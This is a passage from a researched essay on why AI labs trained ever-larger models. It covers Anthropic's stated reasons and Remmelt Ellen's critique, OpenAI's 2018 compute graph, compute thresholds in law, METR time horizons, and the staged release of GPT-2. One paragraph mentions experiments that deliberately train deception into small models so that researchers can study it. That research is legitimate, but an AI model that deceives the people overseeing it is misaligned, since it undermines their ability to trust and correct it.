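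The strongest evidence that alerting governments was someone's actual reason for training large models is still the passage in *Core views*, from March 2023, about compelling evidence of danger. It follows three reasons that concern only research, such as that some safety methods work only on large models. *Core views* later names two goals for Anthropic's research, finding better ways to make AI safe and better ways to tell how unsafe it is. If making AI safe proved impossible, the second would let Anthropic "convincingly demonstrate this to others", including the world's institutions that it promised to alert.

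This is written evidence from the time that connects training with alerting, so it rules out the claim that no developer ever gave the reason. But Anthropic proposed to demonstrate that safety techniques fail, which is a laboratory finding about control. That finding could come from a modest model and need not come from a startlingly capable one. The reason is also conditional, since Anthropic would raise the alarm if it found itself in the pessimistic scenario. It wrote that it should act as if it might already be there, but critics have pointed out that it never specified what evidence would show whether it was. Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw no evidence that developers would lack a way to control the technology.

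Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, repeated the argument about compelling evidence in December 2023 at a forum on AI risk organized by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, also repeated Anthropic's motto, "show, don't tell", which had appeared in *Core views*. Both documents immediately explain the motto as releasing a steady stream of safety research, though out of context it sounds like the alerting argument. Kaplan said that this research was meant to give policymakers and researchers insights and tools, so governments are part of the audience, but Anthropic is showing them papers.

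Two other parts of Kaplan's statement fit badly with the idea that Anthropic was building models to startle officials. He told the senators that the systems then available posed no imminent concern. He also described experiments in which researchers deliberately train a tendency such as deception into small models, which are too weak to be dangerous, to study it and measure how it varies with model size. If that works, at least some of the compelling evidence doesn't have to come from a frontier model.

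Amodei has since become more outspoken. He told Big Technology that he had wanted to make his points "more forcefully, more publicly" as more powerful systems got closer. This reason for speaking out would apply equally well if somebody else were building the systems.

### The reasons developers did give, and a case against them

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer and critic of Anthropic, reviewed the justifications for scaling and argued that each was flawed. He calls his post unbalanced and says he wrote it to make the opposing case because Anthropic's staff already argue their side well. He found three main rationales from the OpenAI years, the second of which combines lead time with safety research.

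The first was that progress was inevitable, so someone else would have built the same models soon afterwards. Ellen replies with facts from Hao's book. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, yet its executives fully committed to large language models only after ChatGPT. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This guess affects the sum at the end of the last section. If he is right, $a$, the time by which a demonstration brings the danger forward, was a matter of years for the early GPT models, and OpenAI can't defend building them by saying that a competitor was about to do so anyway.

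The lead time would last only as long as OpenAI stayed ahead. In January 2020 OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws, which a majority of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote. In June it offered GPT-3 to customers through an API, which prompted researchers at several rivals to ask for the resources to follow. According to Ellen, Amodei hadn't intended such a quick commercial release and felt that Altman had misled him. Whoever was to blame, the plan had assumed that OpenAI would withhold its best model, and within months the company was selling access to it.

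Ellen responds to the overhang argument by saying that chips don't simply pile up, because companies that use more of them create demand and manufacturers then make more. He adds that somebody racing with no regard for safety could offer the same excuse. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, had already come to the opposite view. In hindsight, he thought the overhang effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. Neither man supports his view with a measurement.

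The dispute over safety research is the least satisfactory. Ellen says that training models on human feedback made them superficially safe and therefore easier to sell, and that any leading company would have done it anyway because customers and regulators would have insisted. He skips the details of the technical research because he gives it little or no weight. But the whole defence of scaling depends on whether that research was valuable enough to justify the acceleration, so he assumes the answer to the main question.

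Anthropic's side has replied only briefly. The employee who joined in 2021 wrote that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, and disagreed with him about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a safety strategy. The employee did not have time for a detailed rebuttal, and said they were relying partly on information that isn't public. An early investor argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, so refusing to fund them would have changed little.

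Ellen's list of justifications doesn't include "we built it to warn governments." He was looking for justifications to rebut and drew on years of contact with the people involved, and this one would have been easy to rebut. The omission proves little about motive by itself, but it is consistent with Hao's account of the GPT-3 decision.

### What Anthropic did with its models

All these statements can be partly checked against Anthropic's conduct. In *Core views*, Anthropic promised to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", which is hard to square with a plan to train strong models and show them off. In 2025 Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it wasn't sure the model was safe and partly because it didn't want to "kick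 off a race". He thought the delay had hurt the company commercially.

Anthropic says that in 2022 it passed up an opportunity, which would have been an excellent one for shocking the world into action. But a developer that wanted to alert policymakers might still hold back in public, so that it could brief officials privately without informing competitors. Clark's session with the caucus shows that Anthropic was willing to show legislators its model. The delay is therefore evidence only against the idea that Anthropic built more capable models to alert the public.

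At first Anthropic's releases matched the promise. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described the company as slower than OpenAI and others to release products, and Claude 2, released that month, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 in most respects. But in April 2023, a month after *Core views*, the press had obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. That October it was the first to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, though still in a rough test version. Its later models have regularly pushed the frontier further.

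Whether this broke a promise depends on what Anthropic promised, and accounts differ. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier at all. Some employees have said that this was a priority for a time but never a commitment, and one recalled not having had that impression even before joining. In its published statements, Anthropic said only that it would be thoughtful, a standard that almost any release could meet. Ellen concedes that none of the releases he lists, up to late 2024, was a major advance on what rivals had, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI.

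Competition explains the change better than a wish to alert anyone. Officials could have learned what Claude 3 Opus could do without it being sold to programmers. But a company that wanted to keep warning governments by building frontier models would also need customers to pay for the next one.

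## Did charts of computing power warn governments or guide the industry?

Nine months before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI tried to alert policymakers with a graph. In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and four colleagues, including Jack Clark and Greg Brockman, estimated that the compute used to train the largest AI systems had grown 300,000-fold since 2012 and was doubling every 3.4 months. The graph cost much less than a demonstration because it didn't require training a new model. But anyone could read it, including people deciding how many chips to buy.

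### What OpenAI counted

Amodei and his colleagues chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations. They counted the compute used to train a single model because they thought it would track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre would.

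They estimated the computing power used in training in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, they counted the additions and multiplications needed to process one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and by the chips' speed, which they assumed was about a third of the maximum.

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, allows both. Its makers trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics chips, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflops. The chip method gives, in petaflop/s-days,

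$$2\times0.00158\times5.5\times0.33\approx0.0057$$

For the counting method, AlexNet saw 1.2 million images 90 times each, and each viewing took about 0.75 billion paired additions and multiplications. The count doubles because each pair is two operations. It triples because training also involves a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward one:

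$$1.2\times10^{6}\times90\times0.75\times10^{9}\times2\times3\approx4.9\times10^{17}$$

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI printed 0.0058 and 0.0054, presumably because it rounded at different points, but the two methods clearly agree.

At the other end of the graph was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000 gives about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. The number of doublings between them is

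$$\log_2 300{,}000\approx18.2$$

and 18.2 doublings of 3.4 months take 62 months, which is roughly the time between the two systems. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, compute would have grown only about sevenfold.

Some of the points were rough estimates. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 to allow for the larger dataset behind the commercial version. OpenAI aimed for each point to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough on a graph that covers more than five powers of ten. Even if the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

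### How long the trend lasted

The estimated doubling time depended more on the choice of systems than on the arithmetic. In 2022 researchers repeated the count with 93 systems, dating up to February of that year, and got a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 3.4. At that rate compute grows about fourfold in a year, compared with more than elevenfold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

For the period OpenAI had covered, the new count gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so it didn't show that OpenAI had miscalculated. Growth may have slowed after 2017, but the researchers thought it more likely that OpenAI had drawn one line through two groups, ordinary systems and a few far more expensive ones that companies started building in late 2015. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distort the trend by themselves. Most of their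 compute went into simulating games of Go, which is unusual for modern AI, and they came at the end of OpenAI's graph, where they made the line steeper.

The trend was also about to become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated its cost in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Renting Google's chips cost about 450 dollars per petaflop/s-day, so training GPT-3, at 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would have cost at least 1.65 million dollars, though they thought 4.6 million was more realistic. On OpenAI's trend, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than 450 million dollars. They then asked when a single training run would cost as much as some famous projects.

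| What one training run would cost as much as | When, on OpenAI's trend |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy for a year | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips hardly help. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

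Lohn and Musser were right that growth at this speed couldn't continue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of what the trend would have reached 15 months earlier. But compute kept growing quickly. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch estimated that it grew by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 170-fold.

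An official could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from CSET's report. Lohn and Musser wrote that the slowdown might already have begun, and that future progress would probably depend more on better algorithms than on more compute. They advised governments to focus on attracting and training researchers rather than outspending rivals on computing power. ChatGPT came out ten months later. Lohn and Musser had correctly predicted that growth in computing power would slow, but it could slow considerably and still be fast enough to surprise a government.

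### What policymakers heard

OpenAI appealed to policymakers in the last paragraph of its post. It said that even a reasonable chance of rapid growth in capabilities made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use, and to "get out ahead of these trends rather than belatedly reacting to them".

OpenAI's staff also took the message to Congress in person. A month before the graph came out, Clark made the measurement and forecasting of AI one of the three subjects of his testimony to a House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). Brockman appeared before Congress on 26 June. The day before, he compared the growth in compute to a smartphone battery that used to last one day and now lasts 800 years (VentureBeat, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence*, 2018).

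Brockman used the graph in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* to argue that AGI could arrive sooner than commonly expected. He told the legislators that compute could keep growing substantially for at least five years, though he didn't claim to know whether that would be enough. He asked governments to measure AI progress themselves and to begin coordinating internationally, starting with shared measurements. He also said that compute had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase, but the real period was a little over five years. Six years at that rate would have produced about a 1.6-million-fold increase.

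IPWatchdog (2018) reported that Representative Daniel Lipinski asked Brockman why he saw AI developing faster than the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, did. Brockman answered with the compute study. Six weeks after publication, and without a new model, the study's graph gave a legislator something specific to compare with an official report. The exchange counts as attention, but it isn't evidence that Lipinski became more worried or wanted a law.

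OpenAI's advice to governments soon became less urgent. In a later addendum, it presented data going back to 1959, which showed compute doubling about every two years until 2012, and suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research because of how expensive some of that research was becoming. Hernandez made much the same suggestion in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He compared compute to particle accelerators, which he wouldn't want only private companies to own, and said that governments should look at giving academics large amounts of compute.

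A safety argument for this is that academics without compute can't check what companies report. But a government that followed the advice would fund more of the growth that OpenAI had warned about two years earlier.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments eventually wrote compute into law, and several rules now impose extra duties on some developers based on the number of operations in a training run.

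| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | $10^{26}$ | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order required developers of models above its threshold to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. It set a lower threshold, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The two state laws put most of their transparency duties on large companies with models above their threshold.

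The graph's influence on these laws is hard to establish, because more than five years passed between its publication and the US order, and ChatGPT came out in between. The graph did show that outsiders could estimate the compute behind a model well enough to compare models, which a threshold requires. The European Commission's guidelines for developers accept methods similar to both of OpenAI's, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips used and how long they ran.

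In OpenAI's unit, the American threshold of $10^{26}$ is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days. Had the 2018 trend held, somebody would have crossed it around the start of 2022, well before the order was issued. Because the trend slowed, the order preceded models of that size. By Epoch AI's estimates, neither GPT-4 nor Gemini Ultra reached the American threshold, though both exceeded the European one. Gemini Ultra, at $5\times10^{25}$, was one doubling short of the American threshold, or about six months at Epoch's growth rate.

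A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result, an effect Hernandez had already measured. He told Koehler and colleagues that researchers needed 25 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than its makers had used about six years before, and that the reduction for translation was 60 times in three years. If today's models improved only at the slower of these rates, a developer that needed $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 could match the result in 2029 with $4\times10^{24}$, below every threshold in the table. According to *Empire of AI*, Wink's published reader's notes on Karen Hao's book, the AI researcher Sara Hooker is among those who think compute is the wrong measure for deciding which models count as frontier models. The Commission can at least adjust its threshold and apply the same duties to models below it.

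### "OpenAI's Law"

People at OpenAI treated the trend as a target. Hao reports that they called it OpenAI's Law, after Moore's law, and Wink, drawing on Hao's book, noted that they wanted to follow it "maniacally". Chipmakers had similarly planned their products around Moore's law, which helped keep it true.

Hao had already described the link with fundraising in a February 2020 profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review. In March 2017, Brockman and a few others began drafting a plan for reaching AGI. When they saw how fast the compute behind other groups' best results was growing, they concluded that OpenAI couldn't afford to remain a nonprofit. Brockman told Hao that to stay relevant they would need enough capital to match or exceed that growth. In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money.

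If Hao's dates are right, OpenAI was using the trend to plan its own growth about a year before it published the graph as a reason for governments to prepare. In that case, publishing the graph can't have given OpenAI the idea of planning around the trend. The two uses are compatible, since a company can believe that a trend is dangerous and also decide to keep up with it.

The trend existed only because other companies were already scaling too, and for them the graph mostly confirmed that competitors were spending heavily. The post also contained other information useful to them: hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and "absolute limits remain far away". Brockman presented the same doubling trend at a technology conference in 2018, according to O'Reilly (2018), which ran the event.

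Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the head of a chip company could show the graph to investors as proof of demand. He found it much harder to say what the graph meant for how soon very powerful AI would arrive, which was what officials most needed to know, and he had only modestly raised his own expectations of progress. The graph measured the computing power developers put into their models, so officials had to take on trust what those models would be able to do.

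According to Merchant, a technology journalist who studied AI companies' business models, OpenAI had no business model before ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E. Instead, it pointed investors to its pursuit of AGI.

### What the scaling laws added

The 2018 graph showed how much computing power competitors were using, but not how much a model would improve with more. The scaling-laws paper that OpenAI published in January 2020 supplied part of that missing information. Jared Kaplan and his co-authors trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Readers could use this result to estimate how much they would gain by using more compute themselves.

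The paper also gave developers formulas for dividing additional compute between model size and training data. By these formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that this was poor advice and that size and data should grow equally, by roughly three times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using as much compute as DeepMind had used for a model with 280 billion, and Chinchilla did better. DeepMind published this finding too, so every developer could now get more from the same chips.

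Either paper would probably have been of little use to an official. A legislator can't tell from a predicted loss whether a model will help somebody write a virus, and even the researchers couldn't say which abilities would appear at which loss. An investor doesn't need to know that much. If the loss keeps falling and lower losses have so far meant better products, that may be reason enough to pay for the next model.

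By 2023, the scaling laws were part of the case for much larger budgets. In *Improving AI*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the interviewee expected the scaling laws to continue and said the biggest factor in progress was more money. The most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and the interviewee expected models costing about $1 billion the next year and perhaps as much as $10 billion in 2025.

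These scaling laws describe training a model to predict text. Developers now also put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for that. Companies may have measured one without publishing it, but either way, outsiders now have less information to work from than they did in 2020.

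Brockman was still drawing a competitive lesson from compute in 2026, when he suggested in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that if the leading laboratories keep improving at about the same pace, the one with the most compute will win.

### Measuring what models can do

The closest current equivalent of the 2018 graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its chart shows what models can do, in units legislators can understand without knowing what a FLOP is.

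METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of four hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours. The model may finish them in minutes, so the horizon doesn't show that it can work alone for four hours.

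In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts, as it did with compute. METR calculated about 196 days for the period since 2019, but 89 days for the period since 2024. In March it corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth, so the 89-day figure is probably too short. Later in 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both put the doubling time at about four months, though the institute used a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. The institute is part of the British government, so one government is now doing some of the measuring that Brockman asked Congress for in 2018.

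But the best models are now almost too capable for the test to measure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Few of its tasks are long enough, so results on a handful of them can change the estimate a great deal. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to make, because timing a week-long task requires paying an expert for a week.

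## What did the staged release of GPT-2 test, and what did it find?

The compute graph showed legislators how much computation went into a model, but not what the model would produce. GPT-2 wrote text that anyone could read and judge. The announcement included a story that the model had continued from an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation described the unicorns as four-horned and credited their discovery to a fictional but plausible Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI said it had chosen its examples by hand, and that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

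On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a paper, and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code, and the weights of the three larger versions. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 anyway, but it argued that a partial release would limit how many did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences.

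In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called the release staged in May, when it published the next larger model. OpenAI had also slightly miscounted the models' parameters, so the table uses the corrected sizes from its final report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2019).

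| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI published | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (announced as 117 million) | |
| May | 355 million (announced as 345 million) | A Seattle team published small fake-news models and its training code |
| June | | A student in Germany announced a 1.5-billion copy, then kept it back |
| 20 August | 774 million (announced as 762 million) | |
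| 22 August | | Two Brown University students published a 1.5-billion copy |
| September | | Salesforce published a 1.6-billion model, and the Seattle team its largest |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

### Why OpenAI held the model back

The fullest inside account is *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, for which he interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, told him that staff played with the model throughout 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November.

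The model kept improving as its training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport and used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken. He says he wasn't trying to frighten them, but they became much more worried. So GPT-2 first alerted its own makers, through samples of its writing. This gives some support to the idea that seeing a working system persuades people when a forecast doesn't, though OpenAI's staff were already inclined to worry about AI.

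Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI withheld the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as a "symbolic thing". AI researchers normally published their models at the same time as their papers. OpenAI's policy staff thought this habit would become dangerous as models improved. They also thought that if the field never practised holding anything back, it wouldn't be able to start in five years' time, when it mattered. In 2018 several of them had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. One of its authors told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" and that doing something about publication was harder.

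A Google team affected the timing when it published a language model with a related design in January 2019 and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that other laboratories would soon start talking about machine-written text, and that OpenAI should frame the subject first.

OpenAI's staff settled on these reasons after the company had spent months developing GPT-2, so the reasons explain how it published the model but not why it built it.

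Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to deserve the fuss, but how large an advance it seemed depended on the test. One researcher joked on Twitter that its perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on that test, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the previous record was 18.3. This was one of the smallest improvements in OpenAI's table of results. On a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6.

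Shevlane thinks any laboratory that tries this will have the same trouble. AI research advances in small steps across many papers, so it is hard to identify which step made a model dangerous. A laboratory that calls its own model dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, which is why researchers who cared about credit saw the GPT-2 warning as self-promotion.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

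OpenAI wanted to use the months between releases to find out how much harm the larger versions could do. It gave four outside research groups access to the largest models. The groups studied how easily fake text misleads people, how extremists might use GPT-2, what biases its writing showed, and whether anyone could detect text it had generated.

Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and asked how credible they were. In an early round, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. The team later compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale, and readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

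The last doubling in size had therefore added only 0.19 points. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that this made them more inclined to publish the full model, since the public already had a version that was nearly as convincing. Here the staged approach worked as intended, because a measurement taken between releases helped them decide on the next one. However, the small gain from the last step doesn't show that the earlier releases were harmless.

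Detecting GPT-2's text went less well. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple detector that looks only at how often words and pairs of words occur. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest. It did better when GPT-2 picked each word from only the 40 most likely, because such text is unusually predictable, but accuracy still fell from 97 per cent for the smallest model to 93 per cent for the largest. A stronger detector, itself a large language model, was right about 95 per cent of the time for the largest model.

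A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time would be of little use to a social network. Suppose a million messages appear on the network and a machine wrote 1 per cent of them. The detector would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it would also flag 49,500 genuine messages, so more than four in five of the messages it flagged would be genuine. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven would be. In its August update, OpenAI said a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. It also found that detectors did worse if somebody had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller set of texts.

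Researchers at a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four extremist ideologies, and it produced new text in the style of each. They concluded that extremist groups could use such a model to generate propaganda, but they didn't report that any group had done so.

OpenAI also looked for real misuse by watching public online forums and talking to people who track hostile groups. It found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2 but no strong evidence that anybody had done so, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

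It is hard to learn much from that result. OpenAI would have found nothing if GPT-2 was never very dangerous, if the delay had worked, or if a government's propaganda office had used the model secretly. Until late August, the public also had only the smaller versions to misuse. The next ten weeks or so, after the Brown students published their copy, are slightly more informative, because anyone could then download a full-size model and OpenAI still saw no wave of machine-written fakes.

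Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" in April by pointing out that the policy team had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Thousands of researchers could have helped, but OpenAI had to approve every project and took on only four groups. Outsiders resented this, and some complained that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could.

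### How long the delay lasted

The Seattle team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had applied for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered a demonstration version that they could query remotely, without access to the weights or control over how the model picked its words. They decided they couldn't do their research that way, so they built their own model, Grover, between April and late May. They trained it on news articles, and a user could steer it by supplying a headline and a web address. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

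Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that, contrary to OpenAI's view, the greatest risk lay in withholding the model, because researchers who couldn't study it would have no defence when an enemy built one. His team had adapted Grover to detect its own writing and considered that a good enough defence. They held back the largest version at first, partly to avoid annoying colleagues who were more worried, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, whom Zellers checked by searching for their names on Google.

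Shevlane asked Zellers whether releasing a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers said it wouldn't, but he suggested that the comparison failed because people who want to be safe from machine guns should let researchers study them. He also accepted that detectors help only if websites run them and readers care about the results.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it during his vacation and had never worked with this kind of model. OpenAI's published code gave him "basically 80% of what you need". He assumed OpenAI was hoarding its model out of greed. The secrecy was part of the attraction, because, as he told Shevlane, OpenAI had "made GPT-2 a myth" and that made copying it cool. This is close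 to the harm Bostrom described, in which trying to hide something draws attention to its value.

Leahy emailed OpenAI, and the next day Jack Clark explained to him on a video call how Russia had used social media for disinformation. Leahy was impressed but still inclined to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that it mattered whether AI developers got into the habit of taking their time before they had something really dangerous. This symbolic reason for the staged release persuaded Leahy at once, where the misuse reason had not, and he kept his copy to himself. (He later co-founded Conjecture, the company that criticized Christiano's argument about unused abilities.) His copy also turned out to be much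 weaker than the real GPT-2, so publishing it would have mattered less than anyone thought.

Nobody persuaded the next group, the Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, to withhold their model. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version, they put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online for anyone to download. Its test scores were slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than those of the version OpenAI had just published. In September, a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, including that of a conspiracy forum.

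Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download something equivalent to the full GPT-2, and calls the result a partial success. Measured by the release of the Brown copy, the delay was six months and a week. OpenAI withheld its own version for another eleven weeks, though this could no longer stop anyone from getting an equivalent model. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. Cameron admitted that the copies had contributed to the eventual decision to publish.

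Money was less of an obstacle than it appears, because Google was giving away computing power. Shevlane puts the cost of reproducing GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, and Leahy valued his share of Google's machines at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth of computing power, but they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could reproduce the model for under $10,000. The Seattle and Salesforce teams also used Google's computers.

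Google wanted researchers to write their code for its own chips instead of Nvidia's, and for a while its chips were the easiest to train a model of this size on. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for Google. When Leahy told Google's team that he was giving up because his machines were too small, they offered him bigger ones. After the publicity that followed, they asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. OpenAI had been trying to get rival laboratories to cooperate, but Google's offer of spare chips to outside researchers was one of the main threats to its plan.

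### Which laboratories went along

Several groups that had trained similar models followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, wrote in May that it wouldn't publish a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news but held back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. In August Nvidia announced an 8.3-billion-parameter model, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the training code but not the weights. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter model.

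This is the best evidence that the episode changed anything outside OpenAI, but it has weaknesses. Shevlane couldn't get interviews with the people behind the Google and Microsoft models. He heard from Cameron that Nvidia had feared bad publicity and that Microsoft had worried about the risks, and Cameron had an interest in believing that his experiment had worked. A company also has a commercial reason to keep an expensive model to itself. Hugging Face seems to have acted partly out of courtesy, since one of its staff said they had borrowed a great deal from GPT-2 and expected OpenAI to publish it soon anyway.

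Companies could at least enforce such a decision. They review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandals. Universities have no comparable control over what their researchers put online. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, held a dinner to discuss whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing. The guests didn't agree, but one who had just designed a large laboratory's review process was keen to look into adding such a check.

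The Salesforce researchers rejected the whole approach. They argued that a model's effects on society depend on what people do with it after release, and that scientists can't be expected to restrain themselves. They pointed out that training GPT-2 cost an estimated 250,000 dollars, whereas adapting an existing Google model to a reading test cost about 3 dollars. In their view, this meant that a model's makers have no say in what it becomes once it is released. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in costs. Robin argued that because training is expensive and adapting is cheap, the laboratory that pays for the training has a rare chance to influence how people use the model, and gives up that chance by publishing the weights.

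Robin's argument was stronger for the next model than for GPT-2. Students with free computer time could copy GPT-2, but not GPT-3, which cost millions. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights, which gave it more control over misuse and an income.

### What governments got out of it

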